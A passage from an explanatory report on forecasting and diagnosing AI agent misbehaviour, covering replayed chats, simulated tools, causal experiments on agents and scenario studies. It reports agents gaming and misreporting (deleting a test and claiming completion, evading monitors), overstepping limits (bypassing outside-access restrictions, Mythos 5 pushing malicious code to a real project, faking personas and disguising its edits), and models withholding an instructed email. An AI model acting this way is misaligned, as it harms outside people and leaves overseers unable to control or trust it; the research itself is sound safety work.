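| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The conventional tests included suites for scheming and reward hacking as well as ordinary coding and mathematics benchmarks. They were easy to recognize by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in "solution.py". The real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly came from users who were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

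This is strong evidence that replayed chats look like real ones. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In an actual forecast, the candidate model continues conversations that another model began, and this comparison does not show whether it would detect that the earlier turns are not its own. The rate of suspicion could also be higher than average in the few conversations where serious misbehaviour is possible.

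Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, contrary to the easy assumption that models behave better when they recognise a test. A forecast taken directly from those tests would therefore have been too pessimistic. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false.

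### Agents with simulated tools

Testing a chat reply requires little besides the conversation. But a coding agent may call tools hundreds of times, and its next action depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the original run. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the testers want to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the results that the tools would have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4. The simulating model could consult four things:

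- the original run, including any tool failures in it
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run many commands for real
- a database of tool calls and results from other conversations
- network services, with permission to read but not to change anything

The tool failures matter because an unexpected failure often sets off misbehaviour.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated ending to the same run and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four. A rate of 50% would mean that the judging model could not tell the two apart.

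Convincing tool results don't guarantee correct failure rates, so the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own runs. According to OpenAI, the simulated rates of misalignment matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". The simulation also forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study gives no observed rates for GPT-5.5 to check this against. The results therefore show that the simulated environment is realistic for a known agent, but leave open whether it can forecast a new agent's failure rates.

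### Forecasts without private data

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time.

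*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 with observed rates. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the rate seen in real use. But for the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. This is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled chats contain at most two user messages and 3% contain only a greeting.

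Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, the tool whose auditor invents high-stakes situations, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. Ordinary chats may indicate how models behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also consider another explanation, that common faults such as invented facts drive Petri's overall scores too. They repeated the ranking with a different judge and got almost the same order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model and could share a bias toward OpenAI's models.

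Public records of agents at work would help more than old chats. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and some from the nonprofit Transluce's own work. Severe cases of misrepresenting success and of evading monitors each appeared in about 2% of sessions, though these rates were observed after the fact. In one session, an agent asked to update a set of tests deleted one it couldn't convert, then reported the job as complete. Testers could start simulations from such sessions, but they would also need the project's files as they stood at the time.

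OpenAI published the observed ChatGPT rates but not the conversations behind them, so outsiders can't check how its grader labelled them. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce, November 2026) describes a pilot that may provide a partial check. Transluce staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, examining how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

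### Failures that never enter the sample

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, which is another use of importance sampling.

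Noticing a new kind of failure is harder than counting a known one. The researchers calculated that any new misbehaviour in more than about 3 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations would almost certainly occur at least ten times in their sample of 700,000, and they found none. This result rules out such misbehaviour only if the audit detects everything that occurs at least ten times. The evidence that it does comes from a single behaviour, calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

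Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities that the old model lacked. If a company gives its model access to users' bank accounts for the first time, no past conversation contains a payment that could go wrong. The four models in the study were incremental releases in one series, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

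Long runs combine both problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel. Earlier models had given up when they reached the restrictions on outside access, but this one spent an hour finding a way around them and then posted its results on a public website.

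The earlier models' runs would have given a simulation little relevant information. Williams and colleagues note that the original run helps the tool simulator less when the new agent takes a very different path, and an agent that continues for an hour after its predecessor stopped is doing things the original run never recorded. From that point, the simulator has to invent the restrictions' responses, so whether the agent escapes depends partly on whether the simulator happens to include a weakness like the one in the real system.

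## What do experiments on an agent show that watching it does not?

The shop's developer can use a forecast to estimate how often an agent will delete tests, but not to learn why it deletes them. Suppose she goes through thousands of old runs and finds deletions in 8.2% of the runs in shops with an "old tests" folder, and in 2.8% of the runs elsewhere. The folder may not be the cause, because these folders are more common in shops with old code, where many tests are already broken. Say that 80% of shops with the folder have old code, compared with 20% of the rest, and that the agent deletes tests in 10% of its runs on old code and 1% of its runs on new code. She would then see the same 8.2% and 2.8% even if the folder had no effect on the agent.

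The age of the code is a confounder. It influences both the folder and the deletions, so the two vary together even though neither causes the other. In 2021, Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind set out a method for distinguishing such correlations from causation and tried it in six small grid worlds. They said they did this because they had often misread the behaviour of their own agents.

### Two agents in a maze

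The first world is a T-shaped maze. The agent walks up a corridor and turns left or right, and a pill that gives a reward lies at one of the two ends. The floor is either grass or sand. Grass always comes with a pill on the left, and sand with a pill on the right. (The paper's description of the maze pairs them the other way round, but its results only make sense with this pairing.)

Agent A trained only in these two mazes, while Agent B trained with all four combinations of floor and pill. In unaltered mazes both agents reach the pill in more than 98% of runs, so an observer would have no reason to prefer either.

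The analysts then chose one of the two mazes at random, decided at random whether to move the pill to the other end, and let the agent walk. In separate runs they changed the floor instead.

| How often the agent goes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| left, when the pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| right, when the pill happens to be on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| left, when the analysts put the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
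| right, when the analysts put the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| left, when the analysts lay grass | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| right, when the analysts lay sand | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Agent A follows the floor and reaches the pill only when the floor happens to lead there. Agent B follows the pill, so changing the floor has almost no effect on where it goes.

### Conditioning and intervening

The first and third rows both describe what the agent does "if the pill is on the left", yet for agent A they differ by 46 percentage points. To state the difference exactly, Déletang and colleagues use a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one per variable, that give each variable's value as a function of its causes and of chance. For the maze, the equations are

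$$C = U_C \qquad F = f_F(C) \qquad R = f_R(C) \qquad T = f_T(F, R, U_T)$$

where *F* is the floor, *R* is the side the pill is on and *T* is the end that the agent chooses. *C* is the confounder, the hidden factor that makes grass and left-hand pills appear together. The *U* terms stand for chance.

An analyst can use such a model to answer three kinds of query. An association, $P(T=l \mid R=l)$, is how often the agent went left in runs where the pill happened to be on the left. An intervention, $P(T=l \mid \mathrm{do}(R=l))$, is how often it would go left if someone put the pill on the left. The do-operator replaces the equation for *R* with *R* = *l* and leaves the other equations unchanged, so the floor still depends on *C* but the pill's position no longer does.

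A counterfactual concerns how one past run would have gone had something been different. For example, suppose the agent went left to a pill on the left, and the analyst wants to know whether it would have gone right had the pill been on the right. The probability that it would have is $P(T_{R=r}=r \mid R=l, T=l)$, where $T_{R=r}$ is the end the agent would have chosen with the pill on the right.

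The association and the intervention use the same two facts about the agent, namely how often it goes to a left-hand pill on grass, $q_{\text{grass}}$, and how often it does so on sand, $q_{\text{sand}}$. They weight these facts differently:

$$P(T=l \mid R=l) = q_{\text{grass}}\,P(\text{grass} \mid R=l) + q_{\text{sand}}\,P(\text{sand} \mid R=l)$$

$$P(T=l \mid \mathrm{do}(R=l)) = q_{\text{grass}}\,P(\text{grass}) + q_{\text{sand}}\,P(\text{sand})$$

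The second equation is the adjustment formula. It weights each floor by how common it is overall, instead of by how common it is in mazes with a left-hand pill.

The paper gives only the totals, but they fit if 53% of the mazes had grass and agent A went to a pill on the "wrong" side for the floor in 1.7% of runs. In unaltered mazes a left-hand pill always lies on grass, so grass gets all the weight:

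$$0.996 \times 1 + 0.017 \times 0 = 0.996$$

Once the analysts place the pill themselves, it tells them nothing about the floor, and both floors count:

$$0.996 \times 0.53 + 0.017 \times 0.47 = 0.536$$

Agent B goes to the pill 99.6% of the time on either floor, so the weights make no difference to its result.

The shop's developer can apply the same formula to her records. If half of all shops have old code, the adjusted deletion rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%, with or without the folder. She doesn't need an experiment for this, but she does need to suspect that the code's age might matter and to have recorded it. She also needs runs with every combination of code age and folder, including old code without the folder and new code with it.

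The maze records do not meet that last condition. They include no mazes with a left-hand pill on sand, so watching the agent for longer could not have produced the 1.7% figure, and the analysts had to create the missing mazes. Placing the pill at random also breaks its link with every confounder, including those nobody has thought of. But moving the pill showed only that agent A does not follow it. To learn what the agent follows instead, the analysts had to guess that it was the floor and test that guess with a separate change.

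### What the simulator contributes

The agent and the maze both run inside the simulator, so the analysts can keep the random seed and move only the pill. Any difference between the two runs then comes from moving the pill. They can rewind and branch many times to produce a tree of runs that share a beginning.

Some branches contain events that the system would never produce by itself, such as a lava tile suddenly appearing beside the agent. Ordinary runs contain no information about what follows such an event, so the analysts start new runs from the altered state and estimate the probabilities for that part of the tree separately.

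The analysts estimate each probability by counting runs, after adding one imaginary run for every possible outcome. This avoids probabilities of exactly zero or one. An agent that succeeded in all of 250 runs would score 251/252, or 0.996. That score appears repeatedly in the results, and because about 1,000 runs were spread over four kinds of maze, it may often mean that the analysts saw no failures. By the 3/*n* rule, an agent with no failures in 250 runs could still have a failure rate as high as 1.2%.

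Déletang and colleagues call their investigations "mechanistic", a word many researchers now reserve for work on a network's internal computations. Here it refers to cause and effect in behaviour. The explanation "agent A turns left because of the grass" does not involve neurons, and it would stay the same if a different network produced the same behaviour. The analyst can choose how detailed to make the explanation.

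### Memory, generalisation and a single observed run

The second experiment tests whether an agent remembers a cue. A grass or sand tile at the start of a wide corridor indicates whether the reward is on the left or the right. The agent sees only the tiles next to it, so the cue is out of sight by the time it has to turn. Even so, an agent with internal memory and one without it both choose the correct end in at least 97% of runs.

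The agent without memory reaches the correct end by walking along the wall on the side where the reward is, so its position in the corridor serves as its memory. To show this, the analysts let each agent see the cue and, after three steps, moved it to the opposite wall. The agent with memory still reached the correct end 99.6% of the time. The agent without memory followed its new wall and reached the correct end in 10.7% of runs after a grass cue and 0.4% after a sand cue.

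A coding agent could also store information in its surroundings. If it seems to remember which bugs it has fixed, it may just be reading a to-do file it wrote earlier. The developer could check by editing the file halfway through a run.

For generalisation, the analysts used a square room with one reward in it. One agent had trained with rewards all over the room, the other only with rewards in the southern quarter. Tested in the south, they succeeded in 98.8% and 96.5% of runs. The analysts then moved the reward to each quarter in turn:

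| Reward in the | Trained on the whole room | Trained in the south |
|---|---|---|
| south | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| west | 0.988 | 0.711 |
| east | 0.987 | 0.507 |
| north | 0.985 | 0.230 |

The southern agent's average over the four quarters of the room is 61%, which hides the fact that it nearly always succeeds in one quarter and usually fails in another. The paper attributes the decline to distance from the south. That fits the low score in the north but doesn't explain why the east is so much worse than the west. The paper suggests dividing the room more finely as a next step.

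In the fourth experiment, the analyst cannot rerun anything, as happens when the agent works in the real world or its owner does not let outsiders use the simulator. The analyst has only one run, in which an unknown agent went through an open door into one of two identical rooms and took the red pill rather than the green one. The analyst wants to know whether the agent would also have taken the red pill if the other door had been open.

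The analysts trained two reference agents, one rewarded for red pills and one for green. Each took its own colour 99.6% of the time. If both types are equally likely beforehand, a red pill makes it 99.6% likely that the unknown agent is of the red type. The probability that it would have taken red in the other room too is then

$$0.996 \times 0.996 + 0.004 \times 0.004 = 0.992$$

Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this number. It depends entirely on the reference agents. If the unknown agent took whichever pill was on its left, and the rooms were mirror images, the calculation would still give 0.992, because the reference group included no agent of that type. The developer would have the same problem if she had one transcript of a deletion and no access to the agent, because she could only reason from how similar agents behave.

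### Which agent leads, and which path matters

Two agents, one blue and one red, stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One leads, choosing a direction at random. The other tries to copy it in the same step, but moves at random 10% of the time. An observer sees that they usually move together but can never tell which one leads. Let *B* and *R* be the directions in which the blue and red agents step. The probability of a pair of steps is $P(B)\,P(R \mid B)$ if blue leads and $P(R)\,P(B \mid R)$ if red leads, and these two products are always equal.

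The analysts broke the tie by forcing the red agent to the left. If blue leads, it ignores the push and steps left half of the time. If blue copies red, it usually steps left as well, and the published results fit a copying rate of about 89%. So if blue goes right, the probability that blue leads rises from 0.5 to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.11} \approx 0.82$$

and if blue goes left, it falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.89), or about 0.36. A single push is weak evidence, but pushes add up. After five in which blue followed red each time, the probability that blue leads would be about 5%.

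Google DeepMind (2022) later applied this kind of causal discovery to whether a system contains an agent. It defined agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when their actions begin to affect the world differently, and described experiments for detecting this adaptation.

The last of the six experiments traces a cause through an intermediate step. A reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and a key opens the door. One agent trained with both open and closed doors and sometimes leaves the key behind when the door is open. The other trained only with closed doors and always fetches the key. Both reach the reward in about 98% of runs or more. The analysts wanted to know whether the state of the door influences each agent's success by changing whether the agent picks up the key.

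They measured each link by intervening on it. Let *D* be the state of the door, let *K* be whether the agent has the key, and let *S* = 1 if the agent reaches the reward.

| Probability | Trained with both doors | Trained with closed doors |
|---|---|---|
| Success, with the key forced on the agent | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Success, with the key withheld | 0.497 | 0.334 |
| Takes the key, door set to closed | 0.998 | 0.998 |
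| Takes the key, door set to open | 0.513 | 0.996 |

Then they chained the links together:

$$f(d) = \sum_k P(S=1 \mid \mathrm{do}(K=k))\,P(K=k \mid \mathrm{do}(D=d))$$

For the agent trained with both doors, this gives

$$f(\text{closed}) = 0.979 \times 0.998 + 0.497 \times 0.002 = 0.978$$
$$f(\text{open}) = 0.979 \times 0.513 + 0.497 \times 0.487 = 0.744$$

The difference of 0.234 is the path-specific effect, which is the door's effect through the key. For the agent trained with closed doors, the difference is 0.001. That agent needs the key as much as the other does, but the door does not influence whether the agent fetches the key.

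The 0.234 shows that the path exists, but it doesn't mean that open doors lower the agent's success rate by 23 points. With an open door, the agent reaches the reward 99.5% of the time. The 0.497 is an average over open doors, where the agent doesn't need the key, and closed doors, where it does. Because the agent leaves the key behind only when the door is open, the average exaggerates how much this reduces its success. Finding the practical effect would require measuring the key's effect on success separately for open and closed doors.

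### What the six experiments leave open

The grid worlds contain a handful of variables with two or four values each, and in the maze, the two kinds of floor are visible on the screen. Déletang and colleagues warn that analysts can't expect such simplicity in general. Finding the right hypothesis and experiment takes ingenuity and a lot of work, and the researchers did not know how to scale up this process, for instance by automating it.

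The paper also does not quantify the uncertainty of its results. Each probability comes from a limited number of runs, so an analyst could underestimate how often an agent fails. The paper recommends confidence intervals for future work. With a thousand runs, large differences such as 0.996 against 0.536 are reliable, but small ones such as 0.996 against 0.987 may be due to chance.

A more important weakness is that, although the analysts worked under black-box rules, the study used pairs of agents trained to differ in a chosen way. The results show that the right experiment can tell such agents apart, but not how often an analyst who did not know the difference would think of that experiment. The paper suggests that the method would also work on language models such as GPT-3, where choosing the hypotheses, variables and interventions would probably be the harder part.

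### Learning a model by giving instructions

Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019), at Arizona State University, had already automated part of this choice in *Asking the Right Questions*. Their program learns what an agent can do by giving it instructions. A delivery robot, for example, has actions like "load the truck" and "drive". For each action, the program has to find the preconditions (what must be true for the action to work) and the effects (what the action changes). The user supplies the vocabulary, such as "the package is in the truck".

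Testing every possible model would take far too long. An action may require a statement to be true, require it to be false, or require neither, and it may then make the statement true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. Two of these nine combinations are redundant because the action would produce what it already required, so seven remain. With two actions and five statements, there are $7^{10}$ possible models, or about 280 million.

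The program therefore settles one detail at a time. To find out whether loading requires the truck to be at the package's location, it sets up partial models that differ only in this detail. It searches for a starting situation and a short plan for which two of these models predict different outcomes. The robot carries out the plan in a simulator, and the program records how many steps worked and where everything ended up. It discards the partial model whose prediction was wrong and every full model built on it. Discarding one partial model eliminates three models at the next level of detail and nine at the level after that.

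*Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) shows that the models its program learns meet a definition of a causal model based on Joseph Halpern's work. It describes interventions with Judea Pearl's do-operator. The program intervenes first by setting the starting situation, which reveals the actions' preconditions, and then by dictating the actions, which reveals their effects. On ten standard planning problems, it needed between 17 and 535 queries. It also found the correct model for two agents that reported their situation only as images.

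The paper compares this with FAMA, a program that learns from records of behaviour without choosing the situations. If all the starting points in the records happen to be blue, such a program may conclude that the robot can drive only from blue places. The observer would then be making the same kind of mistake that agent A made about the floor of the maze. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as more records came in, so it was hard to know when to stop. It ran out of memory on two of the larger problems. FAMA received random records of three steps each, and better-chosen records might have helped it.

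These models have a narrower scope than the maze experiments. Because the program dictates the plan, the models show what happens when the robot follows an instruction, but not what the robot would do on its own. Applied to the shop's coding agent, the same method could establish that the delete command removes a test, but not when the agent would choose that command, which is what the developer wants to know.

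The guarantees also hold only if the same action in the same situation always has the same result, the program can observe everything relevant, and the agent does not change during testing. Later work relaxed some of these conditions. The same three authors' *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) looks for high-level abilities that nobody has listed in advance, since one can learn little about what a game-playing agent can achieve from a list of its keystrokes. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) allows for outcomes that depend on chance. Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, extend the approach to systems such as large general-purpose models that plan a series of actions. They use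 Monte Carlo tree search, which also guided the ACAS X tests, to create the test tasks and rule out hypotheses.

### Can software choose the hypotheses?

All of these programs choose among hypotheses stated in a fixed formal language. A language model can also propose causes in ordinary words. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that does this for odd behaviour in chat models. CHIVE collects 30 answers to each of thousands of prompts, and one model picks out answers that look strange. An investigating model then proposes possible causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and collects 30 new answers to see whether the behaviour becomes rarer.

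In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short function with parameters named "max" and "min". It described the function's results as running from 2 to 9, when they run from 2 to 11, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left everything else alone, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. An investigation takes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs one or two dollars, so the labour that worried Déletang and colleagues in 2021 has become cheap, at least for single replies with a cause in the prompt. (Experiments on language models that act as agents need more elaborate changes to the situation, and replaying a failed run is harder still.)

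Teaching the system which behaviours are worth investigating took more manual effort than any other step. The system also considers only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of answers, which excludes nearly all the rare failures that testers worry about.

Karvonen and colleagues think that finding the right hypothesis is now the easier half of the problem. They took four strange behaviours that three of the team had earlier helped to explain by looking inside a model, described each one without its cause, and asked two versions of Claude Opus for their five best guesses. For every behaviour and both versions, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The test covered only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. Still, if a model needs only a few dozen guesses to find the right cause, the main task is to choose experiments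 that distinguish between those guesses.

Reading a network's activations is another way of watching it, and it did not replace the experiments. Karvonen and colleagues gave a model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that translate activations into words or labelled features did not improve the model's predictions. One tool's output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the relevant feature of the prompt, but it described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims from such tools as suggestive only.

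Automated investigators can also choose bad experiments. In a student project, Wu, Zhang and Zhang had ten models from 2025 or earlier try to identify 20 hidden functions by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 92.5% of the tasks and did better than a group of MIT undergraduates. In the weaker attempts, models often settled on an idea too early. One function shifted each letter by an amount that depended on its alphabetical rank within the word. GPT-4.1 kept trying words whose letters were in alphabetical order. In those words a letter's rank is the same as its position, so the tests could not show which one determined the shift. GPT-4.1 concluded that it was position, and when it finally tried an unsorted word, on its nineteenth query, it overlooked the contradiction.

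CHIVE has safeguards against such errors. A second agent receives a description of each edit and tries to reproduce the effect with its own wording. For Gemma, 1,433 of 1,637 claims about the effect of an edit passed this check. Another 139 were then excluded because the edit had changed more than one thing at once.

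## Which features of a situation lead an agent to misbehave?

CHIVE tests one proposed cause at a time. A tester can also compare many causes in a single experiment by varying them all randomly and independently. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI did this with 12 features of a situation, which they call factors. They placed 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 samples of behaviour.

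Each workplace gives the model a chance to commit one unsanctioned act. In one, a user asks the model to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and the model may fail to send it. In another, the model ranks messages for a chief executive and may suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. In a third, the model reviews transcripts from copies of itself and may recommend deployment despite signs of reward hacking. A second language model judges whether the act occurred.

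The six factors that the researchers call strategic come from the instrumental convergence thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that agents with very different goals would benefit from some of the same means, such as staying in operation. If a model misbehaves to achieve a goal, its behavior should depend on whether someone plans to replace it and whether misbehaving would work. The thesis doesn't predict that the other six factors would affect behavior in this way.

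| Factor | What varies |
|---|---|
| **Strategic** | |
| Goal instruction | Whether the model's standing instructions give it a goal |
| Goal conflict | Whether the model's goals clash with those of the people around it |
| Threat | Whether the model faces replacement, another threat or none |
| Oversight | Whether people will apparently review its actions |
| Efficacy | Whether misbehaving would achieve the intended outcome |
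| Reasoning privacy | Whether anyone can supposedly read its reasoning |
| **Non-strategic** | |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | Whether, and how, the instructions discourage misbehaviour |
| Independence instruction | Whether they tell the model to act alone or consult people |
| Reasoning instruction | How they tell it to think about the task |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material the scenario contains |
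| Date | The day on which the scenario takes place |
| Tag | The label the model must put around its reasoning |

Setting the factors at random has the same benefit as moving the pill at random in the T-shaped maze. A threat of replacement appears about equally often with and without oversight, so the effect of one can't be mistaken for the effect of the other. Every sample also provides evidence about all 12 factors.

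### Measuring an effect in odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Järviniemi and colleagues fit a logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds as a sum with one term for each factor:

$$P(\text{unsanctioned act}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+c_1(F_1)+\dots+c_{12}(F_{12}))}}$$

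Here *b* is the baseline for a particular model in a particular workplace, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the amount the current value of factor *i* adds to it. Changing one factor therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed number, called the odds ratio.

Suppose a tight deadline doubles the odds that the shop's coding agent deletes a test, and a vague bug report triples them. Together they multiply the odds by six, which would raise a deletion rate of 1% of runs to 5.7%, and a rate of 50% to 86%.

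A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by 5.2 and the second by only 1.17. The developer sees five times as many deletions after the first rise and only 8% more after the second. Similarly, going from 96% to 98% roughly doubles the odds, because it halves the number of runs in which the agent behaves well.

The formula has no term for combinations of factors. If a threat matters only when there is also a goal conflict, the regression averages its effect over all situations, so the estimate is too small for situations with a goal conflict and too large for those without one.

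### What mattered

Four factors had the largest effects: giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with what people want, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult someone. In 92% of the cases where goal instructions or goal conflicts had a clear effect on a particular model in a particular workplace, they increased misbehaviour. Threats and claims about privacy changed behaviour in the expected direction less consistently, and the effects of oversight and efficacy were weaker still.

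To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers fitted the regression with the strategic factors only, with the non-strategic ones only, with all 12 and with none. Let *S*, *N* and *T* be how much better each of the first three predicts the data than the last, measured in log-likelihood. The strategic share is

$$\frac{S-N+T}{2T} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S}{T}+\frac{T-N}{T}\right)$$

which averages what the strategic factors explain by themselves and what they add once the others are already in the regression. The result was slightly over half, and most of the 17 models with enough data fell between 30% and 70%. Järviniemi and colleagues find it somewhat unclear what to infer from this number. It depends on what happened to be on the list, since a more forcefully worded instruction or a milder threat would have shifted the balance.

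The small effect of efficacy may be more informative about motive. A model that misbehaves to bring about a result should misbehave less when the act can't succeed, but the models mostly didn't. The researchers treat this as some evidence that the models responded more to the salient parts of the story than to the consequences of their actions. They add that the scenarios often discussed threats and conflicts over several paragraphs but conveyed efficacy more subtly, so some models may have missed it.

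The balance between strategic and non-strategic factors showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Goal conflict had larger effects on more capable models, though this varied a lot between models. The effects were largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, especially in the workplace with the chip purchase. There, these models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict. When there was a conflict, they often held the email back and asked the user for clarification despite the deadline. This counts as unsanctioned behaviour because they did not follow the instruction, but a cautious human assistant might have done the same.

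Irrelevant filler increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's. Filler seemed to matter more in more capable models, but that trend is misleading because the effect differed by company.

### The danger of tuning a scenario

In the first versions of the workplaces, the models typically did nothing wrong, so the researchers had to change the scenarios until misbehaviour appeared. Many studies of misbehaviour do this, and it can make a feature of the scenario look like a cause when it isn't one.

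Suppose the shop's developer suspects that her agent deletes tests when a message threatens to replace it. She writes 100 versions of the scenario, all containing the threat, and runs each 20 times. Unknown to her, the agent deletes a test in 5% of runs of every version, with or without the threat. There is still an 80% chance that at least one version produces four or more deletions. She picks that version, removes the threat and runs it another 20 times. She will probably see about one deletion and conclude that the threat made the agent several times more dangerous. She could expect the same drop if she had removed the weather forecast instead.

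This is circular analysis. She chose the scenario because it gave a high count, then treated the return to a normal count as the effect of her change. She could catch this mistake by rerunning the original version too, but a subtler one would remain. The chosen wording may produce more deletions only when combined with that particular threat, because she kept adjusting the wording with the threat in place. Fresh runs would then confirm that removing the threat reduces deletions in this scenario, but they wouldn't show that the agent has a general tendency to protect itself.

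Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against this in two ways. They tested each change to a workplace on randomly chosen combinations of the factors and aimed for changes that increased misbehaviour on average across those combinations, so scenarios with a threat had no special advantage over scenarios without one. They also picked the models for these trials at random, so that no model would look worse because they had tuned the scenarios to it.

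The researchers therefore consider their comparisons between factors fairly safe. But people optimised the workplaces to produce misbehaviour, and the same factors may matter more or less in an ordinary office. Some models also recognised that they were in a test. There were only 11 workplaces, several of them variations on one scenario, so a result that holds in most of them may still depend on what those scenarios have in common. The researchers found it hard to build more because each had to accommodate nearly all 12 factors.

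### An incident worked backwards

In the July 2026 incident at AISI, the misbehaviour happened without anyone designing a scenario to provoke it, and the investigators had to find its causes afterwards.

The agents were supposed to find a hidden piece of data on simulated networks, but in 10 of the 122 runs they took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI traced 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

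In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project that had nothing to do with the test. It invented several people and used accounts in their names to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. After someone questioned the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it had written.

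Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of 35. These counts are poor estimates of failure rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

AISI named several conditions that may have contributed. The tests had open internet access, the developers' filters against cyberattacks were off, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions, and it's not possible to tell from the records alone how much each condition mattered.

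### Replaying the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which the institute published in October, reports an experiment on the most serious run. A long run produces more text than a model can take in, so the agent's software periodically has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The investigators produced such a summary when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They edited the summary, let the model continue from it for up to 50 turns, and recorded whether it continued the attack. A language model without internet access simulated all responses from the outside world.

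In every version, the investigators replaced "personas", the original summary's word for the real people, with neutral wording. They then added up to 16 randomly chosen clarifications. These included statements that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, that the attack would affect real people, and that no machine in the exercise used the project's code, so the attack would not lead to the hidden data. The investigators ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

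Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The clarifications did change its answers to direct questions. With about four of them, it said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

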